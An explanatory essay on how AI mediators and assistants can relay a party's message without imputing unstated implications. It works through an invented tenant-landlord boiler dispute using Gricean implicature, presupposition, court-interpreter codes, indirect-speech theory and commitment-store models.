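# How AI mediators should represent a person's position without imputing unstated implications

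## What a relay can add to a person's words

In mediation, a neutral third party helps people in a dispute reach their own agreement. Much of the work is telling each side the other's position. *A Framework for AI-Supported Mediation in Community-based Online Collaboration* (2025) cites a catalogue of 30 types of speech act that mediators perform, including restating positions. Language models now do this work too, both as mediators and as everyday assistants that summarize a difficult email or soften an angry one. A relay is a restatement of one party's words for the other party, its recipient. Whoever writes a relay has to decide whether to include only what the party said or also what the party seems to mean, want or stand by.

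In an invented dispute, Dana, a tenant, writes to Lee, the landlord: "I have paid for two boiler repairs since March. Some of the neighbours have had theirs replaced. I'm not sure I can go on like this." An assistant tells Lee that Dana has paid for two repairs since March, that the neighbours have had their boilers replaced, and that Dana wants a replacement and will move out otherwise.

Only the summary's claim about the repairs repeats something Dana wrote. Dana wrote "some" about the neighbours, but the summary's claim reads like "all". Dana at most hinted at wanting a replacement, and moving out is one of several guesses about what Dana's last sentence means.

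### What Dana said and took for granted

The vocabulary for sorting these claims comes largely from the philosophy of language. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) tied what a speaker says closely to the conventional meaning of the words. A hearer still has to fill in details such as who "I" is, when the speaker spoke, and which sense an ambiguous word has. Once Lee knows that Dana wrote the message and in which year, the sentence about the two repairs has a definite content, which the assistant reproduced.

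An entailment is a statement that must be true if what Dana said is true. Dana's first sentence entails that Dana has paid for a boiler repair since March. An assistant that reports an entailment of a true sentence cannot introduce a falsehood, but it can still mislead. If it reported this one to Lee, Lee would think there had been only one repair.

A presupposition is something a speaker takes for granted while making some other point. When Dana says "I'm not sure I can go on like this", Dana takes for granted that things have been this way for some time. Verbs such as "stop" and "continue" carry similar presuppositions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) lists many other triggers, including "know" and definite phrases like "the prime minister". The usual test is to negate the sentence or turn it into a question and see whether the assumption remains. It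 does in both "Dana can't go on like this" and "Can Dana go on like this?" Dana's own wording already passes the test, since the assumption survives the doubt expressed by "I'm not sure".

A relay can easily add a claim unnoticed by presupposing it. Suppose the assistant had told Lee that Dana regrets not reporting the fault sooner. Lee might deny that Dana regrets anything and still take it for granted that the report was late. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* gives a similar example, in which a hearer concludes that a woman drank some home-brewed beer whether told that she regrets drinking it or that she doesn't.

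### Grice's theory of implicature

The demand for a new boiler is what Grice called an implicature, something a speaker conveys without saying it and the hearer works out from context. Nothing Dana wrote entails or presupposes it. In Grice's opening example, someone asks how a mutual friend is getting on in a job at a bank, and the other person answers that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The speaker is hinting at something more, perhaps that the friend is the sort of person to give in to temptation, but hasn't said it.

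Grice explained such hints by treating conversation as a joint activity with some accepted purpose. His cooperative principle asks each participant to contribute what that purpose requires at that point in the talk. Four groups of maxims spell it out:

- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.
- Quality: do not say what you believe to be false, or what you lack adequate evidence for.
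- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, which includes avoiding obscurity and ambiguity, being brief, and putting things in order.

Grice thought of his conversational maxims as ordinary rules of sensible cooperation. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six.

A remark carries an implicature when it would breach the cooperative principle unless the speaker also believed something they didn't say. The hearer sees no sign that the speaker has stopped cooperating and so infers that unstated belief. If the speaker knows the hearer can infer it and does nothing to block the inference, the speaker has implicated it.

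Dana's sentence about the neighbours yields two implicatures by this route. The maxim of Quantity gives "not all of the neighbours have had their boilers replaced":

1. Dana wrote that some of the neighbours have had theirs replaced.
2. "All of the neighbours" would have been more informative, no harder to write, and more useful to a tenant with a complaint.
3. A cooperative writer in a position to make the stronger statement would have made it.
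4. Dana did not make it, so Dana presumably does not believe it.
5. Dana can expect Lee to reason this way and has done nothing to prevent it.
6. So Dana implicates that not all of them have.

Linguists call this a scalar implicature, because "some" and "all" lie on a scale of strength. The fourth step has a gap, because Dana may believe that some neighbours still have their old boilers, or may not know. Grice used the same maxim to conclude that a speaker doesn't know. In his example, a traveller asks where a friend lives, hears "Somewhere in the South of France", and concludes that the speaker doesn't know the town. A tenant who has talked to three neighbours on the stairs could well not know about the rest. Tone of voice would help to decide, but an email has none. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Implicature*, an unstressed "some" would not ordinarily convey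 "not all" anyway.

None of these readings supports what the assistant told Lee. "The neighbours have had their boilers replaced" is stronger than Dana's sentence, and it conflicts with the scalar implicature, if there is one. If Lee knows of a neighbour with a twenty-year-old boiler, Dana will look like someone who exaggerates.

The implicature "you should replace mine" comes from the maxim of Relation. Grice's model is a motorist who says that he is out of petrol and gets the reply "There is a garage round the corner." The reply would be beside the point unless the speaker thought that the garage was, or at least might be, open with petrol to sell, so that is what the speaker implicates. For Dana the reasoning goes:

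1. Dana complains to Lee about having paid for two repairs, then mentions that some neighbours have had their boilers replaced.
2. As plain news about the neighbours, this has no bearing on the complaint.
3. Nothing suggests that Dana has changed the subject.
4. The remark does bear on the complaint if Dana thinks that Lee should replace this boiler as well.
5. Dana can expect Lee to see the connection, and writes nothing to break it.
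6. So Dana implicates that Lee should replace the boiler.

The assistant's third claim is a reasonable guess, because most landlords would read the message this way. But Grice's pattern requires that Dana *could not* be cooperating without having this thought, and other thoughts would also make the message cooperative. Dana might mean that Lee should refund the repairs, since other landlords evidently bear the cost of failing boilers. Or Dana might mean that all the boilers in the building are reaching the age at which they fail, and that Lee should send someone to look.

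This difficulty is general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* describes two problems for anyone applying Grice's reasoning as a recipe. First, a speaker can normally be cooperative in several ways, so the cooperative principle rarely requires one particular implicature. Second, the recipe also produces implicatures that don't exist. If "several" replaces "all" in the scalar derivation, the same six steps show that Dana denied that several neighbours have new boilers, but nobody would read the sentence that way. The derivation with "all" persuades us because we already knew what the sentence implied.

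In a dispute, it is also harder to infer what someone is implying, because the parties' aims partly conflict. Grice considered grounding his principle in a kind of tacit contract between speakers, but gave the idea up in part because "quarreling and letter writing" did not fit it comfortably. Dana's message is a bit of both. People still imply things when they are not cooperating. Suppose a man is on trial for robbing a bank, and the prosecutor asks if he went there that day. He can answer "I took my mother to the hospital that day" and imply a denial, hoping to deceive. But the hearer can't assume that the speaker is trying to help, and has to rely more on other evidence, above all knowledge of the particular speaker. An assistant with three sentences from a stranger has very little of that knowledge.

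### What Dana could take back

Implicatures are cancellable, meaning that the speaker can withdraw them without self-contradiction. According to Grice, a speaker may add a clause that removes the implicature, or the context may make clear that it was never there. Dana could have written "Some of the neighbours have had theirs replaced. In fact, they all have." The second sentence cancels the implicature "not all" without contradicting the first. Dana could also have written "Some of the neighbours have had theirs replaced, but I'm not asking for that, I'd just like you to cover the repairs." This cancels the implied demand for a new boiler, and everything Dana said remains true. By contrast, "I have paid for two boiler repairs since March, but I haven't paid for any repairs this year" is a contradiction.

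Presuppositions fall in between. The table applies a comparison from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on presupposition to Dana's message.

| | Example | Does it survive inside a negation or a question? | Can Dana withdraw it without contradiction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Dana has paid for a boiler repair since March | No | No |
| Presupposition | Things have been "like this" for some time | Yes, as a rule | Only where the triggering phrase stands inside a negation, a question or the like |
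| Implicature | Lee should replace Dana's boiler | No | Yes |

Bottyan reviews the six characteristics that Grice ascribed to implicatures and argues that only cancellability is useful in practice as a test. But the test can only rule implicatures out. If Dana cannot deny a claim without contradiction, the claim is part of what Dana said or took for granted. If Dana can deny it, the claim might be an implicature, or the assistant might have made it up, as with "Dana is behind on the rent."

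The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on implicature draws a related distinction between implicating, which a speaker does by expressing a belief indirectly, and inferring, which a hearer does by forming a belief. An assistant can infer many things from Dana's message, some of them correctly, that Dana never implicated.

Spelling out an implicature also makes the speaker seem committed to it. Dana, a tenant, at most hinted at wanting a replacement, but the assistant told Lee outright that Dana wants one. If Dana now writes "I only want the repair bills paid back", Lee will think Dana is retreating from a demand, although Dana never made one. An indirect remark gives its author room to manoeuvre, which is often the reason for being indirect, and the relay removes that room.

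An assistant can often avoid this because, as Grice also noticed, most implicatures depend on the content of a remark and survive a change of words. If the assistant had told Lee that Dana has paid for two repairs since March and mentions that some neighbours now have new boilers, Lee could have worked out the hint unaided, and Dana could still have withdrawn it. Implicatures that depend on how the speaker phrased something are exceptions. Grice gives the example of a reviewer who insults a singer by writing that she "produced a series of sounds" corresponding to the score of a song. A summary that says she sang the song loses the insult. A summary can also lose an implicature that depends on relevance, for example by putting the repairs under one heading and the neighbours' boilers under another.

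### What Dana's last sentence leaves open

Taken literally, "I'm not sure I can go on like this" commits Dana only to doubting being able to continue in the current situation. But it clearly conveys more. Dana may be worn out and want some acknowledgement, or may be thinking of moving out, or of withholding rent until somebody fixes the boiler for good. Each reading makes the sentence relevant, and Dana could go on to confirm any of them ("I'm exhausted", "My lease is up in June", "I may have to take the next repair out of the rent") without taking back anything already said.

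Grice held that when several explanations would restore the assumption that the speaker is cooperating, the implicature is the disjunction of them all, and when the list of explanations is open, the implicature is indeterminate. On this account Dana conveyed, roughly, "I am exhausted, or I may leave, or I may stop paying, or something of the sort." A better reader could not find a more definite meaning in the message, and Dana may not have decided on one.

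The assistant reported that Dana will move out otherwise. It picked one option from Dana's open-ended list and replaced "I'm not sure" with "will". It also added "otherwise", which tied the move to the boiler and turned the whole message into an ultimatum. A landlord may well respond to an ultimatum by refusing or by looking for a new tenant.

The assistant has in effect assigned Dana a commitment, which is something a speaker can fairly be held to and must defend or retract if challenged. If Lee asks for the repair invoices, Dana must either produce them or retract the claim. The standard way to take on a commitment is to assert something, but Buchanan and Schiller observe in *Meaning and Responsibility* that speakers are sometimes responsible for more than the literal content of their words and sometimes for less. Dana's "since March" illustrates the second case, because few people would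 call it a lie if the first repair took place on the last day of February.

Whether a person can assert more than their words state is the harder question, and the one that matters for relays. Philosophers disagree about how explicit an utterance must be to count as an assertion of some content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on assertion, Elizabeth Fricker argues that an utterance is not an assertion if the hearer cannot fully determine its intended content. Others object on several grounds. If Fricker is right, Dana has not asserted any plan to leave, even if Dana had one in mind while writing. Whether ordinary listeners hold people to their hints is a separate, empirical question. On either approach, "Dana will move out otherwise" is an imputed commitment, which the relay assigns to Dana although Dana neither stated nor accepted it.

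### Three roles for an assistant

How much harm this does depends on whom the assistant works for and who sees its words before they take effect.

A neutral mediator works for both parties, so each has reason to take its account of the other at face value. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) studied disputes between a buyer and a seller over a refund, negative reviews and apologies. Its mediators, a language model and human novices, had the same written instructions and access to the preferences each participant had entered beforehand. Such a mediator may know what a party wants before the party has told the other side, and must then decide whether to disclose it. Preferences can also change, and when participants restated theirs after the task, their answers correlated only moderately with their earlier ones, at 0.58 on average. Even a correct inference about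 Dana's wishes could be out of date by the time Lee reads it.

When an assistant explains Dana's message to Lee, Lee is its user. Lee may ask what Dana wants, and a helpful reply will include some guesses. The assistant might say that Dana doesn't ask for a new boiler but probably hopes for one, and that the last line could mean several things, so it may be worth asking Dana about it. But presenting a guess as something Dana said is a problem, because Dana will never see the explanation and can't object.

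A tool that rewrites a message before Dana sends it works for Dana. It might turn the three sentences into "I want a new boiler or I'm moving out", and Dana can read the draft and delete the threat. But if Dana is tired and presses send, the threat goes out under Dana's name, and Lee is entitled to treat it as Dana's own word. Dana has then actually made a commitment, which the assistant would only have imputed to Dana in the other two roles.

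### Five views of what a relay may attribute

There are five main answers to the question of what a mediator may attribute to a party:

- A mediator should pass on only what the party said, and leave the recipient to draw any conclusions.
- A mediator should pass on what the party meant, which for Dana probably includes the request for a new boiler.
- A mediator should pass on the interest behind a demand, that is, the need or concern it serves, such as heating that Dana can rely on at a predictable cost.
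- A mediator should pass on the strongest version of the party's position, for instance that repeated repairs are poor value for Lee as well.
- A mediator should pass on only what the party has approved, so that Dana sees the relay before Lee does.

The views differ partly on principle and partly on questions that evidence can help settle. Reporting Dana's hint as a demand harms Dana less if people are bound by what they imply than if they are not. Reporting what was meant requires a reader who infers about as much as Dana's intended reader would, and language models may infer more. Keeping to what the party said is safe only if a model can reword a sentence without changing its meaning. The case for conveying interests depends heavily on whether doing so helps people settle. Under every view, somebody has to be able to check a relay against the original words and tell whether it represents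 the person fairly.

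## The view that a mediator should pass on only what was said

Court interpreters work under a similar rule. Nevada Courts' *Code of Professional Responsibility Commentary* (2025) requires an interpreter to give a complete and accurate rendering "without altering, omitting anything from, or adding anything to" a person's words, and without explaining them. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Code of Ethics* also requires interpreters in US federal courts to preserve the speaker's level of language and correct their own mistakes.

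The rule is strict in practice. Under the Judicial Council of California's *Professional Standards and Ethics for California Court Interpreters* (2013), an interpreter adds information by rendering a plain "yes" as "yes, I did", inserting a "probably" that the witness didn't use, or supplying what seems to lie "between the lines". If a witness says "I, I, I didn't see it", the interpreter must repeat the hesitation in English. Interpreters may not offer two translations of one word, such as "eyeglasses or spectacles", because the jury might think the witness wavered between them.

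The judge and jury have to decide how credible and certain the witness is from the interpreter's version alone. Lee likewise has only the assistant's version of what Dana said. When the assistant turned "I'm not sure I can go on like this" into a plan to move out, Lee had no way to tell that Dana had expressed a doubt.

However, a court interpreter can leave an unclear answer alone because the lawyers are there to ask about it, and most disputes lack that safeguard. If Dana's message is unclear, nobody will clear it up unless Lee thinks to ask.

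### Why people leave things unsaid

Accuracy might be reason enough for the rule in court. In a dispute, another reason is that people often hint on purpose. In *The logic of indirect speech* (2008), Pinker, Nowak and Lee try to explain why people do this even though hints are less efficient than plain statements and easier to misunderstand. Grice treated conversation as cooperative, but Pinker and colleagues think that most relationships mix cooperation with conflict, and that hinting helps a speaker who doesn't know which to expect.

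Their main example is a driver who has run a red light and is thinking of bribing the police officer. A corrupt officer would take the money, and an honest one would arrest the driver for offering it. The driver can say nothing and accept the ticket, offer $50 outright, or remark that maybe it would be best to take care of it here. A corrupt officer will take the hint. An honest officer may understand it equally well but just writes the ticket, because the remark wouldn't be enough to prove attempted bribery in court.

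Suppose that the bribe costs the driver 1, the ticket 3 and an arrest 11, and that half of all officers are honest.

| What the driver does | Cost with a corrupt officer | Cost with an honest officer | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Offers a bribe outright | 1 | 11 | 6 |
| Hints at a bribe | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Hinting has the lowest average cost whenever some officers are honest and some are not, even if the split is uneven. If *q* is the share of honest officers, the average cost is 3*q* + (1 − *q*) for hinting, 3 for silence, and 11*q* + (1 − *q*) for an open offer.

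This result holds only if an honest officer needs plainer words before making an arrest than a corrupt one needs before taking the money. Pinker and colleagues find this plausible, because innocent drivers also make ambiguous remarks and an officer who arrests one of them may face a charge of false arrest. If both officers need equally plain words, vagueness reduces the chances of a deal and of an arrest by the same amount, and hinting is never the best choice. With these costs, the driver should then keep quiet if more than one officer in five is honest and otherwise make the offer openly.

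Now suppose Dana does want a new boiler and can't predict how Lee will react. An obliging landlord would replace the boiler on a hint. A touchy landlord would resent a demand and might refuse to renew the lease, but could hardly hold a remark about the neighbours against Dana. If we score the harm to Dana as 1 for the disruption of getting a new boiler, 3 for another winter of repairs and 11 for losing the flat, Dana faces the same choice as the driver. Dana hinted, which carries an average harm of 2. If the assistant tells Lee that Dana wants a replacement, the average rises to 6.

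Dana might still have done better to ask. If only one landlord in twenty is touchy, and the obliging ones miss half the hints, Dana loses about 2 on average by hinting and 1.5 by asking. But whether asking is better depends on what Lee is like, and Dana probably knows more about Lee than the assistant does.

People also hint when they have no fine or eviction to fear. Pinker and colleagues suggest that a direct request can presume a relationship that the other person doesn't accept. A diner who offers a maître d' money for a table is proposing a trade to someone who expects to assign the tables as he pleases, and a refusal would embarrass them both. The diner can avoid this by saying, "I was wondering if you might have a cancellation." A tenant who will deal with the same landlord for years has reason to be just as careful.

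A hint can be useful even when both sides fully understand it. In another of their examples, Harry invites Sally up to see his etchings and she declines. Both know he was asking for sex, but Sally can suppose that Harry thinks she missed the point, so they can stay friends. If he had asked outright, each would know that the other knew, and so on indefinitely. Pinker and colleagues hold that people keep or change a relationship based on this *common knowledge*, which direct speech creates and hints do not.

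They also propose that people expect a plain statement to keep its meaning when it is passed along, whereas a hint makes sense only in context. This matters because Lee may forward the relayed message. "Dana wants a new boiler" will mean the same thing to a letting agent or a court, but Dana's remark about the neighbours will not.

### Who said it

In *Just saying, just kidding*, the philosopher Elisabeth Camp explains how denying a hint can work even when nobody believes the denial. The hearer infers the hint from assumptions about the situation, the people and the tone of voice, which are hard to prove to anyone else. The speaker can deny the hint as long as some other reading of the words is reasonable. A hearer who spells the hint out takes on responsibility for it, because the speaker can reply, "You said it, not me."

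If the mediator spells out the hint, Dana loses that reply, because Lee takes the neutral mediator's word that the demand is Dana's own.

A mediator who repeats a veiled threat exactly doesn't hide it. This matters because one might doubt that a mediator should protect people who hint. In one of Camp's more sinister examples, bank robbers remark to a cashier what a pity it would be if anything happened to the cashier's nice little family. If a mediator repeated that remark exactly, the cashier could draw the obvious conclusion, just as if the robbers had spoken directly. Camp also doesn't think that hinting always lets the speaker off. Fricker holds that nobody can ever pin an insinuation on a speaker, but Camp replies that speakers are answerable for a message if every reasonable reading of their words commits them to it.

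Most hints are more innocent than this. Camp mentions people who float the idea of a pay rise or criticize how a partner did a household chore. Monaco's *Insinuations, Indirect Speech Acts, and Deniability* lists politeness among the reasons for insinuating something, alongside deniability and strategic advantage. Dana may have hinted only because it seemed rude to ask for a boiler, not to be able to deny it later. If an assistant then asks for one outright on Dana's behalf, it makes Dana look ruder than Dana chose to be.

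### Transformative mediation

Some mediators keep close to a party's words for a different reason. Robert Baruch Bush and Joseph Folger introduced transformative mediation in 1994. In their theory, conflict makes people feel helpless and shuts them off from the other side's point of view, and they most want a mediator to help them get over this. They may well reach an agreement too, but that isn't the mediator's main purpose.

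In reflection, the basic technique, the mediator tells a party what she has heard, in words close to the party's own, without softening them or removing their "sting" (Bush and Pope, 2002, *Changing the Quality of Conflict Interaction*). If Dana said "I'm sick of paying for Lee's boiler", the mediator would say "You're sick of paying for Lee's boiler", not "You'd like to share the costs differently." Dana could then explain the remark, stand by it or tone it down.

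In *Self-Determination, Needs Satisfaction and Moral Growth*, Bush argues that people regain a sense of their own competence by making such decisions themselves. He contrasts this with facilitative mediation, the most common approach, in which the mediator rephrases harsh remarks to make an agreement more likely. On Bush's view, a mediator who improves Dana's wording has made a decision that Dana should have made.

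In reflection, however, the mediator addresses the person who has just spoken while the other party listens, so Dana would be there to object to a mistake, as she would not be when an assistant writes to Lee. Bush and Pope's method therefore supports leaving a party's language alone, but it doesn't show that a mediator can safely restate it without that party present.

In practice, even a trained facilitator does more than repeat. Garcia and Cleven (2024), in *How Reflection Works in Transformative Dialogue/Mediation*, analysed a video of a committee planning a public event on race and trauma, and found 13 reflections. The facilitator repeated many of the speakers' words, but she also left out points and substituted her own words, which to some extent contradicts the theory. Speakers corrected her twice. In one case, a member called Rena talked about the challenge of presenting the event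 and finished by asking "how do we get there from here". The facilitator's reflection ended with "how to present this topic". Rena agreed, but changed it back to "how to get there from here". Both phrases matched things Rena had said, but the facilitator had stressed the wrong one. This was a single planning meeting among colleagues, so it doesn't show how often the same thing happens in a dispute.

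### What a summary leaves out

Rena's correction illustrates a serious objection to this view. A summary that adds nothing to a person's words can still imply something they didn't, because it has to leave something out and readers assume that it includes whatever was important. If the assistant tells Lee only that Dana has paid for two repairs since March, Lee will conclude that Dana is complaining about money. If it reports only that Dana isn't sure about going on like this, Lee may think that Dana is about to leave, or is unwell.

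The interpreters' codes don't help here, because interpreters aren't supposed to summarize at all. Florida's *Code of Professional Conduct* (2016) for court interpreters lists "summarizing" among the forbidden changes. Bush and Pope allow mediators to summarize a long conversation if they don't select from it or drop any issues, but nobody could fully meet those conditions after an hour of argument.

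The best reply is that a mediator should summarize less often. Dana's message is only three sentences long, so the assistant can pass it on as written. If Dana had written three pages, the assistant could cut the repetition, keep every complaint, request and expression of doubt in Dana's order, and attach the letter so that Lee can check the summary against it. The assistant would still have to decide what counts as a separate complaint. A defender of the view has to admit that long messages require some judgement, but can add that attaching the original makes bad judgement easier to catch.

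### When exact words mislead

Another objection is that a complete quotation can still mislead. The Judicial Council of California notes that in some countries, some people use the word "foot" for the whole leg. An interpreter who translates the word literally could mislead a jury about where an injury is.

Camp discusses a case in which the missing context was social. James Comey, the former FBI director, testified to a Senate committee that President Trump had said of Michael Flynn, "I hope you can let this go." Senator James Risch pointed out that the words weren't an order. Comey agreed, but said he took them as a direction because the president of the United States had said them to him alone. Someone who saw only the quotation could easily side with Risch.

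Defenders of the view can reply that it doesn't require literalism. Nevada's commentary rejects word-for-word renderings that distort the meaning, and the Iowa Legislature's *Interpreters' Code of Conduct* (2017) asks for the "closest natural equivalent" of the original message. A California interpreter doesn't silently change "foot" to "leg", but if further questions don't resolve the confusion, the interpreter may ask the judge for permission to clarify the word, making clear that the request comes from the interpreter and not the witness.

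Comey similarly separated the words he reported from the circumstances and from how he had understood them, so Risch could accept the quotation and still dispute the interpretation. A mediator can likewise state context as fact. Suppose Lee had written the day before, "Would you rather have a new boiler or a lower rent?" Dana's sentence about the neighbours would then look like an answer, and an assistant relaying it to Lee's letting agent should include the question. The view is hardest to defend here, because the assistant can't tell which facts the agent needs without some idea of what Dana meant. This is less of a problem when the assistant relays the sentence to Lee, who already knows the question.

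### The relay that this view would send

For a message as short as Dana's, the safest relay is the message itself. If Lee has asked for a summary, the assistant could write:

> Dana reports paying for two boiler repairs since March and mentions that some neighbours have had their boilers replaced. The message ends: "I'm not sure I can go on like this."

This keeps the repairs next to the neighbours' boilers, and the quotation leaves the last sentence as open as Dana left it.

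Dana's wording contains no particular request, but if the assistant added that Dana isn't asking for anything in particular, Lee would probably take it to mean that there is nothing to do. If Lee asks whether Dana wants a new boiler, the assistant should answer that Dana hasn't said, and offer to find out.

The risk is that Lee won't ask. A landlord who reads the message as ordinary grumbling may do nothing, while Dana waits for an answer to a request Lee never noticed.

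## The view that a mediator should pass on what was meant

Suppose Lee takes Dana's three sentences for grumbling and doesn't answer them. Two weeks later Dana is angry that Lee ignored a request, and Lee replies, truthfully, that Dana never made one. If a mediator should convey what the speaker meant, the assistant let them both down by passing on only Dana's words when it could see that Dana wanted something.

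The moderate version of this view adds clear implicatures to what the party said, meaning hints that any reasonable reader in the recipient's place would pick up. A stronger version holds that speakers are also responsible for whatever follows from their words, whether or not they have thought of it. Defenders of either version don't want the mediator to pass on every guess about what the party meant.

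### How loosely people use "said"

Ordinary English usage supports the moderate version. In *On an Alleged Connection between Indirect Speech and Theory of Meaning* (1997), the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Ernie Lepore argue against the assumption that a sentence means whatever correctly completes a report of the form "A said that ...". They give examples of reports that people accept even though they differ greatly from the speaker's words.

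In one example, someone asks Professor H whether Alice passed her exam, and he answers, "I didn't fail any students." It is fine to report that Professor H said Alice passed, although he didn't mention her. In another, Bill Clinton describes his economic programme at length, and a journalist reports that Clinton says he'll cut taxes. The report can be true even if nothing in the speech translates as "I'll cut taxes".

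A paraphrase is sometimes a better report than the speaker's own words. Suppose a listener says of an awful philosophy talk, with heavy sarcasm, "That was, like, really good." Anyone who wants to know how the audience took the talk should be told that this listener didn't like it much. Replacing a word with an exact synonym can also mislead. If Benson tells a class that a fortnight is two weeks, a student who reports that Benson said two weeks are two weeks makes him sound foolish.

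Cappelen and Lepore conclude that a good reporter considers what the speaker was doing and what the audience knows and needs, rather than acting as a "mere conduit" for content. If George says that John is leaving for Berkeley, a reporter can tell someone who wants a lift that John is going to northern California.

These are two philosophers' judgements about English, though most readers will probably share them. Cappelen and Lepore also claim only that each report is correct in some contexts. In one of their examples, Billy says, "I want to visit mom and dad during the holidays." They think we can tell cynics, who doubt that anyone still visits family, that Billy says he will visit his parents. But if we tell his mother the same thing, she may start cooking for his visit. The report presents a wish as a plan, much as the assistant presented Dana's doubt as a decision to leave. Loose reports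 do no harm when the recipient doesn't depend on the detail they get wrong, but in a dispute the recipient often does.

Other philosophers want to keep a stricter sense of "said". Mark Richard, in *Semantic theory and indirect speech* (1998), defends a link between a sentence's meaning and what a speaker *literally* says by uttering it literally. *What is meant by 'what is said'?*, another reply to Cappelen and Lepore, argues that the assumption they attack is plausible if "saying" has roughly the sense Grice gave it. In that sense, Professor H said that he failed nobody and only implicated that Alice passed. Cappelen and Lepore had already responded to the appeal to literal saying. They argue that people who ask "Is that literally what he said?" want the exact words, so ordinary usage doesn't supply the special sense the theory needs.

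A mediator doesn't have to settle this debate, but must expect it to cause quarrels. If the assistant writes "Dana said you should replace the boiler", it may be using "said" as loosely as the journalist did. Lee may then write back, "You said I should replace your boiler", Dana will answer, "I never said that", and both will have a point. The assistant can avoid the quarrel by keeping "said" for what Dana wrote and using another verb for what Dana seems to have meant.

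### Keeping track of commitments

The stronger version of the view comes from the study of argument. In 1970 the logician Charles Hamblin proposed that each participant in a discussion has a commitment store, a running list of the statements that the others may hold that participant to. Rules determine how each move changes the lists:

1. Dana writes, "I have paid for two boiler repairs since March." This goes into Dana's store.
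2. Lee objects that the first repair was in February. Dana can now defend the statement, perhaps with an invoice, or withdraw it, which takes it out of the store.
3. Dana produces the invoice and Lee concedes the point. The statement is now in Lee's store as well.

A commitment in this sense is public. Walton asks whether commitment is a state of mind or something we infer from what people say and do in a conversation, and he reads Hamblin as holding the second view. Hamblin's commitment store is a kind of "persona", a reconstructed profile of a participant's beliefs that may differ from what the person believes. A store can contain contradictions. It also doesn't automatically contain everything that follows from its contents, so someone has to draw the consequence and confront the participant with it.

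Walton and Erik Krabbe developed the idea by letting the rules vary with the type of dialogue, so a tenant bargaining over rent doesn't take on the same commitments as one trying to prove that a boiler is dangerous. They also allowed for "dark-side" commitments, which are unstated and emerge only as the discussion proceeds.

The philosopher Robert Brandom built a theory of meaning on a similar idea. On his account, everyone in a conversation keeps score of what each person is committed to and what each is *entitled* to, meaning what they have good enough reason to claim. Lee may record that Dana is committed to the claim about the neighbours but doubt that Dana is entitled to it, if Dana only heard it on the stairs.

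Speakers *acknowledge* some commitments, typically by asserting them. Other people may *attribute* further commitments to them, because these follow from the acknowledged ones. Each scorekeeper works out what follows with the help of their own beliefs, so the scores can differ. Suppose that the neighbours Dana has in mind also rent from Lee. Lee and the assistant know this, but Dana doesn't. The assistant could report Dana's remark in two ways:

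- Dana says that some of the neighbours have had their boilers replaced.
- Dana says, of some of your other tenants, that they have had their boilers replaced.

Philosophers call the first report *de dicto* and the second *de re*. For Brandom, both report the same commitment. The first specifies it in terms Dana would acknowledge. The second uses the reporter's beliefs to identify the people Dana was talking about, and puts those beliefs in the "of" phrase, outside what Dana says. If the assistant wrote "Dana says that you have replaced your other tenants' boilers", Lee would hear an accusation of favouritism, although Dana doesn't know who owns the other flats.

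Few people talk about their neighbours in "of" phrases, but everyday English can draw the same distinction:

| What the assistant passes on | Possible wording | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Something Dana stated | "Dana says that some of the neighbours have had their boilers replaced" | Dana |
| Something Dana apparently hinted at | "I think Dana wants you to do something about the boiler" | The assistant, until Dana confirms it |
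| Something that follows only with facts Dana didn't mention | "Some of those neighbours are your tenants too" | The assistant |

Scorekeeping works less well for hesitant statements. *Brandom's deontic scorekeeping model and the assertive family* argues that the model can't account for speech acts that resemble assertions but carry a weaker degree of commitment. "I'm not sure I can go on like this" is arguably such a speech act. If the assistant could only record Dana as committed or not committed to giving up, either entry would be wrong. A relay therefore has to convey both what Dana said and how firmly Dana said it.

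### Premises that nobody stated

People also leave out parts of their arguments. Pragma-dialectics, a theory of argumentation developed by Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, has ten rules for resolving a difference of opinion reasonably, one of which covers unexpressed premises. As quoted in *Ten Rules for Ethical Arguments*, it forbids a party to "falsely present something as a premise" that the other side left unexpressed, or to deny a premise that they themselves left implicit.

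Suppose Dana was arguing that Lee should replace the boiler because some of the neighbours have new ones. The argument needs an unstated premise to connect the reason to the conclusion. The weakest that works is "If some of the neighbours have new boilers, Lee should replace Dana's", which van Eemeren and Grootendorst call the *logical minimum*. It adds almost nothing, so they normally look for the *pragmatic optimum*, a more informative premise that the context supports. Here that might be "Landlords should keep their flats up to the standard of the building."

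An assistant can easily supply a premise that is too strong. "Landlords must give their tenants anything that a neighbour has" would also complete the argument, but Lee could refute it in one line, and Dana would have lost an argument that Dana never made. *Hidden Premises, Hidden Treasures?* (2010) points out that van Eemeren and Grootendorst themselves admit that the context sometimes supports nothing beyond the logical minimum. That may well be true of three sentences from a stranger.

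The other half of the rule applies to Dana. If Lee replies that other people's boilers are irrelevant, Dana can drop the argument, but can't fairly say "I never suggested they were relevant" and go on using them as a reason.

Spelling out a premise can help Lee too. In *The Dialogical Force of Implicit Premises. Presumptions in Enthymemes* (2013), Macagno and Damele observe that a speaker who takes something for granted shifts the burden of proof, because the hearer now has to show that it is unacceptable. Lee can do that more easily if the assistant has said what the premise seems to be. But all this assumes Dana was arguing for a new boiler. If Dana wanted a refund, the missing premise is different, so the assistant first has to decide what Dana meant.

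### Choosing between interpretations

The parties aren't impartial about what was meant. Macagno and Capone (2015) note in *Interpretative Disputes, Explicatures, and Argumentative Reasoning* that people can interpret other people's words, and their own, in whatever way suits their goals. A mediator therefore needs a method that doesn't simply take one side's word for it.

Macagno and Walton (2017), in *Establishing Commitments Between Ambiguity and Misquotation*, propose one. They treat a disputed interpretation as a conclusion that needs evidence. Much of the evidence consists of presumptions, assumptions about what is usually the case that hold until something tells against them. They distinguish four kinds:

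- what people usually do with a remark of this sort in this type of conversation
- what the words usually mean
- common facts, customs and habits
- what this particular speaker values, wants or tends to do.

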